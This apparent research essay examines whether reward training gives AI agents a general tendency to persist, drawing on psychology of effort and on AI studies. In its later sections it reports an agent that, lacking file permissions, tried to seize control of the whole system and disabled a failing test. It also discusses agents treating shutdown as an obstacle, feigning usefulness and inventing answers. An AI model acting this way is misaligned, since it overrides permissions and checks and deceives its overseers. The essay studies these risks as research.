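Clay and colleagues point out that a reward could reduce interest in one task while making effort in general more attractive. A child paid to read difficult books might read less once the money stopped, yet be more willing to attempt difficult sums. They therefore tested people on arithmetic instead of offering them more of the memory task. Most studies in the undermining dispute measured interest in the rewarded activity itself, so they cannot confirm or refute learned industriousness. Those studies also mostly used activities that people already enjoyed, whereas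 nobody had much interest in copying nonsense words, so a reward could not reduce that interest much.

*The effect of choice and reward on motivation and performance*, a 2026 study, describes the debate as longstanding and controversial. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 review, notes that rewards can undermine interest but cites an analysis of 65 data sets from people with intellectual and developmental disabilities, in which the average effect did not differ from zero.

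### The expected value of control

Psychologists have also developed formal models of how people decide how much mental effort to make. The best known is expected value of control theory, which Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen published in 2013. Control here means directing one's thoughts or actions towards a goal when habit would lead elsewhere. In the Stroop task, for example, people see the word "red" printed in green ink and have to say "green", which takes control because reading the word is automatic.

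In its simplest form, the theory gives each amount of control this value:

value of control = chance of success × payoff − cost of control

People then choose the amount with the highest value. The next table applies the formula to a hard task with a prize of 10, again with invented figures.

| Control | Chance of success | Average pay | Cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
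| Moderate | 0.3 | 3 | 1 | **2.0** |
| Full | 0.4 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Moderate control is best here because the extra effort of full control would add more unpleasantness than expected reward. Full control would be best if the prize doubled, if effort became half as unpleasant at every level, or if full control raised the chance of success to 0.5. An observer would see the person work harder in all three cases, but only the second change matches Eisenberger's claim that effort has become less unpleasant.

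Under the formula, the reward rule also affects effort within a task. If the person gets 10 just for finishing, and can finish without control, any control is wasted. If the reward is 0 for no control, 5 for moderate control and 10 for full control, full control is worth 7.5 and is clearly the best choice, even if the person usually fails.

People seem to consider their chance of success as well as the reward. *Expectations of reward and efficacy guide cognitive control allocation* reports two studies in which people performed best when they expected a large reward and thought their effort would affect whether they got it. This suggests that a large reward may do little for a pupil who thinks trying is useless.

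Clay and colleagues accept the general approach but think the formula should also include a term for the intrinsic value of effort, which would differ between people. Without it, the theory cannot easily explain why people would choose harder sums when there is no payoff.

### Learning what control is worth

Working out the value of control for every situation would itself take time and effort. Lieder, Shenhav and colleagues (2018), in *Rational metareasoning and the plasticity of cognitive control*, proposed that people learn to estimate it from features of the situation, such as the colour of a word or the kind of picture on a screen. They call this the learned value of control. A simplified version of their formula is:

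learned value of control = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … − cost of control

Each f stands for one feature and equals the amount of control if that feature is present and zero if it is absent. Each w is a weight that reflects how rewarding control has been when that feature was present. A new situation that shares features with old ones immediately gets a value, so the model predicts transfer.

The model fitted the results of five earlier experiments better than two simpler models did. In one experiment, by Bugg and colleagues, people named the animals in pictures that had animal names printed over them. For some species the printed name was usually wrong, so people had to ignore it. They later did better on new pictures with wrong names if the animal belonged to one of those species. They had evidently learned to use control for a whole category of pictures. This is still near transfer, because a new picture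 of a cat is much like an old one.

In another experiment, Bugg and colleagues gave people two cues to when control was needed, the typeface and another feature, which both carried the same information. To the researchers' surprise, people learned no better with both cues than with one. The model predicts this result because the more one cue already predicts, the less the model learns about the other. This resembles blocking, in which an animal fails to learn about a new signal for food if an old signal already predicts the food perfectly.

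### An illustration with shared features

An invented example shows how reward for several hard tasks could affect the value of a new one. Suppose a person trains on n hard tasks and receives a reward of 10 for each. Each task has one unique feature, such as being about anagrams, and one feature that all hard tasks share, such as the feeling of strain. The person always uses one unit of control, and for now the example ignores any downside to using control.

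All the weights start at zero and follow the delta rule. After each task, the weight of every feature that was present changes by a fixed fraction of the error, which is the reward minus the sum of those weights. Suppose the fraction is a tenth and a task with two features earns a reward of 10. The first time, the person expects nothing, so the error is 10 and both weights rise to 1. The next time, the person expects 2, so the error is 8 and both weights rise to 1.8. If the person does only this task, the weights level off at 5 each.

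With n tasks, the shared weight rises whenever any task comes up, while each task's own weight rises only when that task comes up. The shared weight therefore always equals the sum of the tasks' own weights. If each task's own weight ends at u, the shared weight ends at n × u, and the two must add up to 10. So u is 10/(n + 1), and the shared weight is 10n/(n + 1).

| Training tasks | Weight of each task's own feature | Weight of shared feature |
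|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 |

A new hard task has the shared feature and a feature of its own whose weight is still zero. The person therefore values it at 5 after training on one task and at 7.5 after training on three. Further practice at a single task would never raise the figure above 5, which fits Eisenberger's finding that students wrote the longest essays after varied training. (Lieder and colleagues use a more complex learning rule, but it gives the same result here if the person starts out equally unsure of every weight and the rewards are almost free of noise.)

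If all the training takes place in the same room, the room is present whenever the shared feature is, so it gets as much of the credit. After three tasks, the shared feature and the room each have a value of about 4.3. The person now values a new hard task at 8.6 in that room but at only 4.3 elsewhere, compared with 7.5 when the room was left out of the calculation. An experimenter who was present throughout the training would have the same effect.

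Easy tasks also affect the weights. Suppose the person does three hard tasks and three easy ones in the same room, and each easy task also has its own feature. The table shows where the weights settle on average under the three reward rules from the start of the section.

| Rule | Pay for easy and hard tasks | Weight of room | Weight of feature shared by hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 and 4 | 6.3 | −1.7 |
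| Completion | 10 and 10 | 7.9 | 1.6 |
| Effort | 2 and 10 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

If every task is rewarded on completion, the person learns mainly to value being in the room. The strain of hard work keeps a little value, but a hard task would be a net loss if its extra effort exceeded 1.6. Rewarding success gives strain a negative weight, as Clay and colleagues' argument implies, and only rewarding effort gives it a large positive weight.

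These weights are expectations of payment, but Eisenberger's theory is about how unpleasant effort is. Expectations should change once people discover what a new task pays. The arithmetic problems in Clay's experiments paid nothing, so each one should have lowered the value of strain a little, and the gap between the groups should have shrunk, but it lasted through all 50 problems. The model could explain this if people found it rewarding to get a problem right, which Lieder and colleagues allow for in their simulations. Otherwise, the result fits a change in how people feel about effort better than a change in what they expect to earn.

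### Using control where it does not pay

If people judge the value of control by adding up the features of a situation, they should sometimes try too hard. For example, someone who has learned that message alerts are worth attending to may also attend to one while driving. Bustamante, Lieder and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Overexert Cognitive Control in a Stroop Task*, tested this with 30 adults.

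On every trial, participants saw a colour word in ink of another colour and chose whether to name the ink or read the word. Only one choice earned points, which were worth money, and participants had to learn which by trial and error. In training, naming the ink earned points whenever certain ink colours or certain words appeared, but these colours and words never appeared together.

The experimenters then combined these colours and words and reversed the rule for the combinations, so that reading the word earned the reward. Reading is also easier than naming the ink, so people had two reasons to read. But the colour and the word had each been associated with reward for the harder response, so a person who adds up the two associations should be especially inclined to name the ink.

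Participants named the ink too often on these trials. The odds of this mistake were nearly twice as high as on comparison trials where reading was also rewarded but the colour and word had favoured neither response in training. They improved with practice, but still made many mistakes after 40 trials with the misleading combinations. Tiredness cannot explain the mistakes, because tired people should have preferred to read.

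The experimenters also varied the share of later trials that included just one of the features that called for naming the ink. The share was zero, a fifth or half, with ten people in each group. People who saw more of these trials wrongly named the ink more often on the misleading combinations, as the model predicted.

The model predicted no difference between the groups on the comparison trials, which had no colours or words in common with the trials that the experimenters had made more frequent. Yet people in the groups with more of those frequent trials also named the ink more often on the comparison trials. Bustamante and colleagues suggest that people had learned a general value of control for the whole session, and had learned it faster than the value of particular colours and words. When the researchers changed the model to allow this, it fitted the results.

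A general value of control would be the closest thing in this research to learned industriousness, but the evidence for it is weak. Bustamante and colleagues thought of the explanation only after seeing the data. Naming the ink was rewarded on half the later trials in every group, so it is unclear why its general value would have differed between groups. Everyone did a single task in a single session, so the apparent general readiness to use control may have been only a habit of naming the ink.

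## The argument that AI training would instil general persistence

In the model that Lieder and colleagues built, reward for using control on one task raises the value of control on other tasks with shared features, whatever effort feels like. Training with rewards might spread a tendency to persist between an AI model's tasks in much the same way. The argument that it would has four premises and a conclusion:

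1. Training rewards attempts that took long work.
2. The model has internal features that are common to long work on different tasks.
3. Training strengthens these shared features, and not only features specific to each task.
4. Nothing else in training removes the shared features or ties them to particular cues.
5. The model will therefore persist in tasks and settings that its training did not include.

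The first three premises are at least partly plausible. The fourth is the easiest to attack because developers can choose to make it false.

### Whether training rewards long work

Developers increasingly train agents (models that use tools such as a browser or a command line) on tasks that take many steps. The agent described in *Marathoner* (2026) can work for several hours and make hundreds of tool calls. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 363 ordinary computer tasks, such as spreadsheet work and scheduling. Successful attempts typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use.

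An agent that gives up early on a long task usually earns little or nothing. Suppose an agent has the same chance of stopping at every step. If that chance is 5%, the agent finishes a 40-step task 13% of the time and a five-step task 77% of the time. If it is 1%, the figures are 67% and 95%. The lower chance of stopping makes the agent about five times as likely to finish the long task but only about 23% more likely to finish the short one, so training on long tasks should reinforce persistence much more strongly.

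However, most training rewards success regardless of effort. A rat that must press a lever nine times for a pellet can't get it with one press, but a model gets full reward for solving a problem in ten steps even if other attempts took a hundred. Failed attempts may also be the longest, since an agent that never finds the answer can continue until its budget runs out. Long work would then lead to failure more often than to reward, which is Clay's worry about paying people for success. Some developers also penalise length. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training with a penalty proportional to the number of tokens used.

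Other training schemes come closer to rewarding effort. *Tev* (2026) describes 1,170 training environments that reward verified progress along the way, so fewer long attempts end with no reward. Mehta and colleagues rewarded effort directly. An attempt that met fewer than half of a task's criteria could still earn 0.05 for each of its first six tool calls, 0.05 for ending normally and 0.05 for using more than three different tools. An agent that met a tenth of the criteria could therefore earn 0.40 instead of 0.10.

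In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people want with their beliefs about how to get it. A reward for tool calls is an example, since nobody wants tool calls for their own sake. But this reward stops growing after six calls, so it encourages an agent to get started more than to keep going.

The first premise holds in a limited form. On tasks with no short solution, training rewards attempts that don't stop too soon. That is enough for the rest of the argument, but this kind of reward teaches an agent to continue until the task is done rather than to do as much work as possible.

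### Features common to long work

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found good evidence of a shared feature in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They compared the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, for hard and easy mathematics problems. The difference pointed in almost the same direction at every level of difficulty and was present before the models began writing their reasoning. Adding this difference to the activations made the models reason for longer. Subtracting it shortened their reasoning, including on a general test of language understanding.

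The intervention worked largely by changing how likely the model was to produce the marker that ends its reasoning. A general tendency to stop earlier or later is close to what the argument depends on. But these models end all their reasoning with the same marker, so some shared control over it is almost inevitable. Sheng and colleagues did not study other ways an agent's work can end, such as a final message to the user or a call to a tool that submits the result. Most of their models also came from one family, Qwen.

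A feature in a model's activations can correlate with long work without causing it. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that researchers could read a problem's difficulty from a model's activations, but altering the activations along that direction changed the length of the reasoning by no more than 5%. Strengthening such a feature might therefore not increase persistence. Even an intervention that does lengthen reasoning may not produce more useful work. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) reports that a moderate push away from stopping extended the reasoning, while a strong one caused models to loop.

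The shared feature could also be something broader, like a character trait. In Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a language model in effect plays a character, the Assistant, whose traits explain much of the model's behaviour. If training on long tasks made this character more diligent, the model should be more diligent wherever it plays the character. The same training might equally make the character more like a sensible engineer who knows when to ask for help. Anthropic is unsure how much of a model's behaviour the idea explains, and whether it will still apply as training with rewards grows longer and more intensive.

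*Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* proposes that persistence is one of several general capabilities behind success on long tasks. But in its preliminary results, a simple test of adaptability predicted coding scores best. Models that do well on long tasks may be better at changing their approach, and so need less persistence.

### What reward strengthens

Every reward can strengthen a feature that all the tasks share. This is why the strain common to all hard tasks gained the most value in the earlier example. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes AI behaviour, makes a similar case by comparing reinforcement learning with how language models learn to predict text. A model learns general patterns as well as memorising particular passages, and training changes the general patterns more overall because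 they apply more often.

The same essay explains why this may not happen. If training uses only a few kinds of reward, a set of narrow habits can earn as much reward as a general tendency to persist, and may be quicker to carry out. An agent could have one habit of rerunning failed software tests and another of rechecking spreadsheet totals, and neither would keep it working on a poem. According to the essay, narrow habits should do worse when training keeps introducing new situations, so a wide range of tasks should favour the general tendency.

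An agent that has trained only on code is therefore a hard case for the argument. Code is present whenever the agent does long work, so much of the credit for reward can go to code, as it went to the room in the earlier example. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner makes a related point: thoughts of reward might help with both mazes and sonnets, so training on both could reinforce those thoughts, while each task's own routines would gain strength only in their own setting. Training on both could likewise reinforce persistence if it helps with each.

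Training on one kind of task often improves performance on another, but the improvement may come from something other than persistence. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a model whose scores on a web-browsing test rose during training, before it had trained on any browsing tasks. This could reflect persistence or better searching. Mehta and colleagues trained a model on tasks that did not include coding problems. When given coding problems after this training, it ran formal tests far more often than before but made slightly fewer calls to look things up. It seems to have acquired better working habits, with little sign of a general tendency to do more.

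### What else a model learns in training

Agents probably get little practice at giving up. Developers need tasks that a program can score, and they tend to discard tasks that do not work properly. Mehta and colleagues, for example, dropped 27 of their 430 tasks because they relied on services that limited how often an agent could use them, or because they failed to run reliably. Discarding such tasks makes scores more meaningful, but it also removes some of the situations in which an agent ought to stop and report a problem. *AbstentionBench* (2025) reports that training models to reason made them worse at declining questions that have no answer, as one would expect if training seldom rewarded them for declining.

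But developers can reward stopping too. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, trained small models partly on questions with missing information. A model that correctly declined to answer earned 1 minus half the share of its reasoning that came after it first mentioned the missing information. If it did so in the fifth of 20 sentences, three-quarters of its reasoning came afterwards and it earned 0.625. If it did so at the same point but stopped after the sixth sentence, it earned about 0.92. The models became better at declining, and their reasoning became 44% shorter on average across questions with and without answers.

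Developers can also tie persistence to a cue. *e1* (2025) describes training that taught a model to adjust the length of its reasoning to an effort setting in the prompt. The training used only mathematics questions, but the setting also controlled the length of answers in other subjects. The model resembles the students who wrote more for the demanding experimenter, except that the researchers deliberately trained it to depend on the cue.

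Agents can also respond to cues that developers add after training. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks that a fault in the computer system made impossible to complete without outside help. Adding a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, cut the share of runs that used up their whole budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. Without the tool and instructions, the agents may have kept going partly because they had no indication that stopping was acceptable.

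A defender of the argument can reply that restraint may be as narrow as persistence. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested their models on new questions from the collections they had used for training, so a model that learned to stop when a sum lacks a number might still search endlessly for a document that does not exist. The reply is fair, but it also weakens the third premise, because training on long tasks could produce a narrow habit too.

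### What remains without feelings

Eisenberger's theory holds that reward makes the sensation of effort less unpleasant. There is no good evidence that long work feels unpleasant to an AI model, or feels like anything. If long work isn't unpleasant to a model, reward has no aversion to reduce, and that part of the theory doesn't apply. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models tended to choose the tasks they rated as more motivating and put more effort into them. These findings cover only ratings and behaviour, and the study does not identify which stage of training produced the pattern.

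A penalty can affect a model's behaviour without the model feeling anything. Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, trained pairs of identical copies of a small language model on a game with two answers, A and B. One copy was likely to earn a reward if it answered B and then A, while its yoked partner got the same rewards whatever it answered. Both lost 0.2 points each time they began with B, which represented the effort of pressing a panel. The yoked copies came to avoid starting with B, much as an animal avoids pointless work, although the penalty was only a number in the training program. The copies that controlled their rewards nearly always started with B despite the penalty, and they later learned a new version of the game faster than the yoked copies.

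So control over rewards can affect later learning in a system that may feel nothing. But Schulz measured how fast the copies learned, not how long they would persist. A test for something like learned industriousness would have to reward copies for one kind of effort and then measure whether they became more likely to make a different kind.

Turner's essay raises a further problem for a close analogy with animals. In Eisenberger's theory, effort gains appeal because it signals something the animal already wants. Turner argues that in the common training methods he considers, the model does not have to want reward or even represent it. On this view, reward may have no appeal to the model, in which case effort cannot gain appeal by signalling it. The writer gwern disputes how far Turner's claim extends and, according to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, holds that a broad range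 of training algorithms do produce systems that aim at reward.

The argument for general persistence does not depend on how this dispute is resolved, because the shared-feature mechanism requires only that training changes parameters that several tasks use. A model that aimed at reward might be less persistent in new settings, since it would have no reason to continue once further work could earn no reward, whereas a model that had merely become less likely to stop would continue.

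### A coding agent with an unanswerable question

An agent trained only on long coding tasks might be asked how many loaves a village bakery sold in 1743, when the bakery left no records. The agent can keep searching archives indefinitely or report that there is no answer. If training lowered its chance of stopping at each step from 5% to 1%, and the change carried over to this task, it would take an average of 100 steps before giving up, instead of 20.

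A fair test would compare two copies of one model, one trained on long coding tasks and the other on short ones, with both earning about the same number of rewards. Researchers should also ask each copy similar questions that do have answers, because a longer search may just be more thorough. A method from Chen and colleagues could help separate the two. They mark the step at which an agent has seen enough to know it is stuck, and count what it does afterwards. In the bakery example, that step might come when the agent learns that a fire destroyed the village's records.

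The copy with long training could behave in several ways, depending on what it had learned.

| What long coding tasks taught | Likely behaviour compared with the other copy |
|---|---|
| To be less likely to stop on any task | Searches longer, even after learning of the fire |
| Habits that apply only to code | Searches for about as long |
| To expect every task to have a solution | Searches longer, but much less so if told that some questions have no answer |
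| To hand in something that looks finished | Invents a figure, perhaps after a short search |
| To repeat familiar actions | Writes and runs code that does not help |

Only the first result would clearly support the argument. The invented figure is a serious possibility, because *AbstentionBench* describes models that express doubt in their reasoning and then give a definite answer anyway. Such a model appears to complete the task without having persisted.

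Coding tasks also have a natural stopping point that a question about a bakery lacks, since a program can check whether the software works. An agent that has learned to work until the tests pass might continue indefinitely on the bakery question because no test ever passes, or stop at once because there are no tests to run. Either result would be better evidence of the agent's stopping rule than of its general readiness to work.

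A long search could also mean that the agent had failed to recognise that the task was impossible. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) removed tools that tasks required and asked models to judge whether the tasks could still be done. Even the best model wrongly chose to continue in almost a quarter of cases. Letting models reason before they decided made them better at spotting impossible tasks and saved tokens overall, so more work at the start can reduce the total.

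### Stopping at a good-enough result

A general tendency to persist could be a practical problem if it keeps an agent working after the result is good enough. Suppose someone asks an agent to make a web page load in under two seconds, and it gets the time down to 1.8 seconds. An agent with this tendency might go on to rewrite parts of the site that nobody had complained about, at the owner's expense.

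The four premises predict less about this case than about the bakery. They explain why an agent might keep working until it succeeds, but the page already meets the target. In training with a simple pass mark, steps taken after that point don't change the reward unless the scoring penalises length or the steps break something, so training would do little to encourage or discourage them. If the score keeps rising with each improvement, further work is rewarded, and an agent could learn to treat a good result as unfinished. Developers who want an agent to stop when a result is good enough should therefore look at how they score results as well as how long the tasks are.

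Persistence on an impossible task can do harm beyond wasting money. In one run that Chen and colleagues describe, an agent had to fix a bug in files it had no permission to change. After five steps, it had enough evidence to conclude that only a person could restore access. It kept trying to write to the files, tried to gain control of the whole system, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when its budget ran out. Chen and colleagues blame training models to complete tasks, but they did not compare the models with versions that lacked such training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, found that telling agents to persist made them break workplace rules more often, but they did not test models made persistent by training.

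Stopping too soon is also a fault. Some of the errors that Chen and colleagues introduced would clear if the agent tried again, so an agent that quit at the first error would fail those tasks needlessly. People need an agent to adjust its effort to the chance of success, and neither a high nor a low general level of persistence provides that.

### Persistence and wider goals

An agent that works for a long time on a task does not necessarily have goals beyond it. Two builders may look equally hard-working as they dig a trench. If the client cancels the job, one may go home without complaint, while the other, who cares about the trench for its own sake, might come back at night to finish it.

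The 2023 essay *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* argues that long tasks in the real world bring surprises, and that an agent has to return to its target after each one to succeed. The essay calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense" and makes no claim about feelings. It adds that an agent good at getting past obstacles may treat a person who tries to shut it down as another obstacle. The target need not be the one its developers intended.

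The essay gives a good reason to expect capable agents to pursue targets within long tasks, but a weaker reason to expect targets that outlast the task. A review posted below the essay points out that an agent could also want to act with integrity, and that this could outweigh its wish to finish. An agent might also persist in a way that never makes turning against people look attractive, and people can choose to keep humans involved in long tasks.

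The link is also looser than the essay suggests because an agent can be persistent without being skilled at overcoming obstacles. For example, an agent that sends the same failed command 70 times does not steer towards anything very effectively. The agent that tried to take control of the system was more resourceful, and clearly went beyond what anyone had authorised. Even so, its actions are consistent with an attempt to fix the assigned bug and do not show that it had a goal of its own.

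Behaviour in training may not reveal which kind of agent developers have. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that agents that behave almost identically in training can behave very differently later, depending on what motivated them. An agent might finish long tasks because it has become less likely to stop, because it follows instructions carefully, or because it wants to look useful until it has a chance to do something else. An agent with a long-term goal could even quickly abandon assigned work that did not serve that goal.

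A better test is to cancel or replace the task and watch what the agent does. An agent that persists only within its task should then stop working on it. If it continues, researchers still have to rule out habit. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) reports that standard reinforcement learning made agents more likely to continue with their old actions after researchers replaced the task. The training also made the agents pay less attention to the task description, so they may have carried on because the new instructions had little effect on them. Evidence of a wider goal would be stronger if the agent responded properly to the new task but took a detour to advance the old one when it could.

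## What trained AI models show about the spread of effort

No published study appears to have tested this argument directly. A direct test would reward some copies of a model for long work and others for short work on the same tasks, then compare how long they persist on unrelated ones. The available evidence comes from research on how much models write after training, whether gains in one subject carry over to others, and how easily developers can increase or decrease persistence.

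Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, came closest. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, to work at a computer's command line by imitating recordings of a stronger model. Every copy learned from the same recordings, but one was trained on only about the first 4,000 tokens of each, and others on the first 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000.

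The 4,000-token copy tended to stop too early. In eight attempts at each task in a standard test, it succeeded 78 times, compared with 111 times for the 12,000-token copy and 110 for the 16,000-token copy. The 16,000-token copy also took longer to succeed than the 12,000-token copy, averaging 12.7 rounds of commands compared with 10.8. In runs where the agent had to recover from a problem, the averages were 15.1 and 12.6. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence.

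Training on longer examples can evidently make an agent work for longer, but the effect was not steady, since the 12,000-token copy had the shortest successful runs of the four. The averages leave out failed runs, so they don't show how long a stuck agent would continue. A copy trained on only the first 4,000 tokens of each recorded run sees an ending only when the run was short, so it may have stopped early because it learned that tasks end early. The experiment cannot show whether reward spreads persistence to unrelated tasks, because the copies learned by imitation and were tested on the same kind of work they were trained on.

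### Longer answers after training

Models such as DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, wrote increasingly long reasoning as their training with rewards went on. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes the same tendency in reinforcement learning more generally. This growth alone is not evidence of transfer, because the reasoning grew longer on the same kind of problem that earned the reward.

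Easy problems give a better clue, because the usual scoring method compares each attempt with the average of its group. When a model solves a problem every time, all the attempts score the same and the problem has no effect on training. Yet *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that answers to easy test problems grew longer during training, though less than answers to hard ones. The models also used more words such as "however" and "wait", which often begin a new stretch of reasoning. The paper's explanation is that training on hard problems makes a model more likely to use these words everywhere, and that each use leads to more reasoning whether or not the problem needs it.

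This is what would happen if reward strengthened a feature shared by all the problems, as the argument's third premise requires. But the study compared hard problems with easy ones, so it shows near transfer at most.

The pattern is much less regular across different kinds of task. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) describes training on six kinds of task separately, with 3,000 examples of each. Answers became longer in mathematics and science, became shorter in coding, logic and questions about tables, and stayed about the same length in simulation problems. Rewarding correct answers therefore does not always teach a model to write more.

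When a model trained on all six kinds of task together, its answers to logic problems first got longer and then shorter, whereas training on logic alone had only shortened them. The paper suggests that what the model learned from the other tasks affected how much it wrote on logic problems. If so, the habit of writing at length spread to logic problems for a while, until the rewards for those problems corrected it. An agent working on a new task without further training would get no such correction.

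*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) measures how training on one kind of request affects the length of answers to another. The researchers trained copies of a small Qwen model, scoring some with an automatic checker and others with a second model that judged answer quality. They then gave the copies everyday requests.

| Training | Average answer to everyday requests (tokens) |
|---|---|
| None | 668 |
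| Automatic checker | 434–440 |
| Mathematics, judged by a model | 400 |
| Web questions, judged by a model | 528 |
| Mathematics and chat, judged by a model | 665 |
| Chat, judged by a model | 729 |

Training with an automatic checker shortened everyday answers by about a third. On mathematics, every trained copy's answers averaged between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the average of 466 before training. These tasks required little persistence, since a 500-token answer is only about a page of text, and rewarding work that lasts hours might have a different effect. But the results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning in general makes models work longer at everything.

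How developers score a model's answers can affect their length more than the task does. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) reports three training runs on questions about sound recordings. Under a standard scoring method, the model's answers shrank almost to nothing. Under the paper's own method, which includes a length penalty, they stayed about the same length. Without the penalty, they grew until training became unstable.

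### Questions that have no answer

A model that keeps reasoning about an unanswerable question is persisting where more work cannot help. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed a necessary number from each of 582 school mathematics problems. A problem might ask how far a runner goes in a week without giving the length of each run. They then compared models trained to reason at length with models without that training.

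| Model | Trained to reason at length | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Declined or asked for the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | No | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| GPT-o1 | Yes | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B | Yes | 519 | 2,302 | 24.6% |

The models trained to reason wrote two to four times as much when a question was missing a number, while the other models wrote slightly less. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4,757 tokens on formulas with undefined variables, such as the logarithm of a + b, and identified only 6% of them as unanswerable.

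This is only weak evidence of a general readiness to keep working, because the models were tested on mathematics questions, a staple of such training, rather than on unrelated tasks. Models from different companies also differ in much more than their training to reason. The two Qwen models make a closer comparison, but DeepSeek's version learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers, so it seems to have learned to reason at length without being rewarded for its own reasoning.

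Fan and colleagues also found that models' responses often included an early remark that information was missing, followed by expressions of doubt, rereadings of the question and guesses at what the user had meant. This is consistent with models having become less likely to stop, but equally consistent with training in which every question had an answer, so that assuming a misreading was usually correct.

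GPT-o1 wrote more than twice as much when a number was missing, yet it declined to answer more often than GPT-4o. A model that reasons at length can therefore still give up. These models are all old now, so the figures are better evidence of what early training with rewards could do than of how current models behave.

### Better answers without more work

Training on mathematics often improves a model's results in other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. They rewarded one copy for correct answers and trained the other to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions. The table gives scores out of 100 on six tests.

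| Test | Before training | After rewards | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
| Questions in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |

The copy that earned rewards improved on all six, while the imitating copy became worse at coding, conversation and following instructions. Huan and colleagues found that the rewarded copy's internal activations and choice of words had changed less, which may explain why it kept more of its earlier abilities.

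These scores measure accuracy, and a model can become more accurate by working for longer, reasoning better, checking its work or answering in the right format. Both copies gained more than 50 points on planning, so rewards cannot be the main reason for that gain. The untrained model may have been bad at giving answers in the required form. The rewarded copy did start using words such as "but" and "so" more readily in mathematics, which could reflect either more reasoning or better reasoning.

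One way to separate skill from persistence is to give the untrained model many more attempts. If it then does as well as the trained model, training may only have made the model try harder. If it still fails, the trained model has probably learned something new. *h1* (2025) describes training a model on chains of school mathematics problems, with rewards only for the final answer. The model improved on harder tests, including competition mathematics and questions about long documents, and used lines of reasoning that the untrained model did not produce even over very many attempts. This is good evidence that training on long problems can teach a transferable skill. Because that skill could explain the improvement, the result is poor evidence that effort transferred.

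*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that accuracy transferred less dependably than Huan and colleagues had reported. After training on identical mathematics problems, a Qwen model and one from Google's Gemma family changed in opposite directions on many other tests. Adding coding problems to the Qwen model's training improved its coding but did not help on every test. Training on harder problems does not necessarily transfer better either. In the study of six kinds of task, harder mathematics problems improved mathematics but made models worse at some easier coding and table tasks. Any test of persistence therefore needs more than one family of models, because a model's earlier training can change how it responds to the same rewards.

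### Settings, penalties and replaced tasks

So far, developers can fairly easily change how persistent training makes a model. The spread of effort would be a serious practical problem if they could not. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* lists several methods that reward long correct answers less than short ones. It also cites evidence that, for the same question and model, answers that are too long or too short are less often correct, so shorter reasoning need not mean worse results.

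An adjustable effort setting shows both the spread of effort and its limits. According to *e1*, the setting did not affect answer length early in training, so the model had to learn what it meant. As training went on, the model wrote less and less, yet its accuracy rose as long as the setting was 70% or higher.

The setting's effect carried over from mathematics to other subjects, including the LSAT, an entrance exam for American law schools. How much the model wrote still depended on the setting, though. A developer who finds a shared control like this could use it to lower effort on every task as well as raise it. It would be more worrying if an agent kept working at the lowest setting after training on long tasks at the highest, but *e1* does not describe such a test.

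Researchers can also train agents to respond when the task changes. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* reports that adding contrasts between task descriptions to agents' training made them less likely, in all three simulated settings, to continue with a task that had been replaced. Their success rate on unfamiliar tasks also rose by 12.7 percentage points in a household simulation, 4.4 in a science simulation and 4.1 in an online shop. In these settings, some of the agents' apparent persistence was a failure to read the instructions.

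Recent commercial agents can also do more in less time. In its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says the model scored 72.6% on a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. Its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Minutes are an imperfect measure of effort, because a faster model can take more steps in less time. But the figures show that an agent can get better results on long tasks without spending longer on them.

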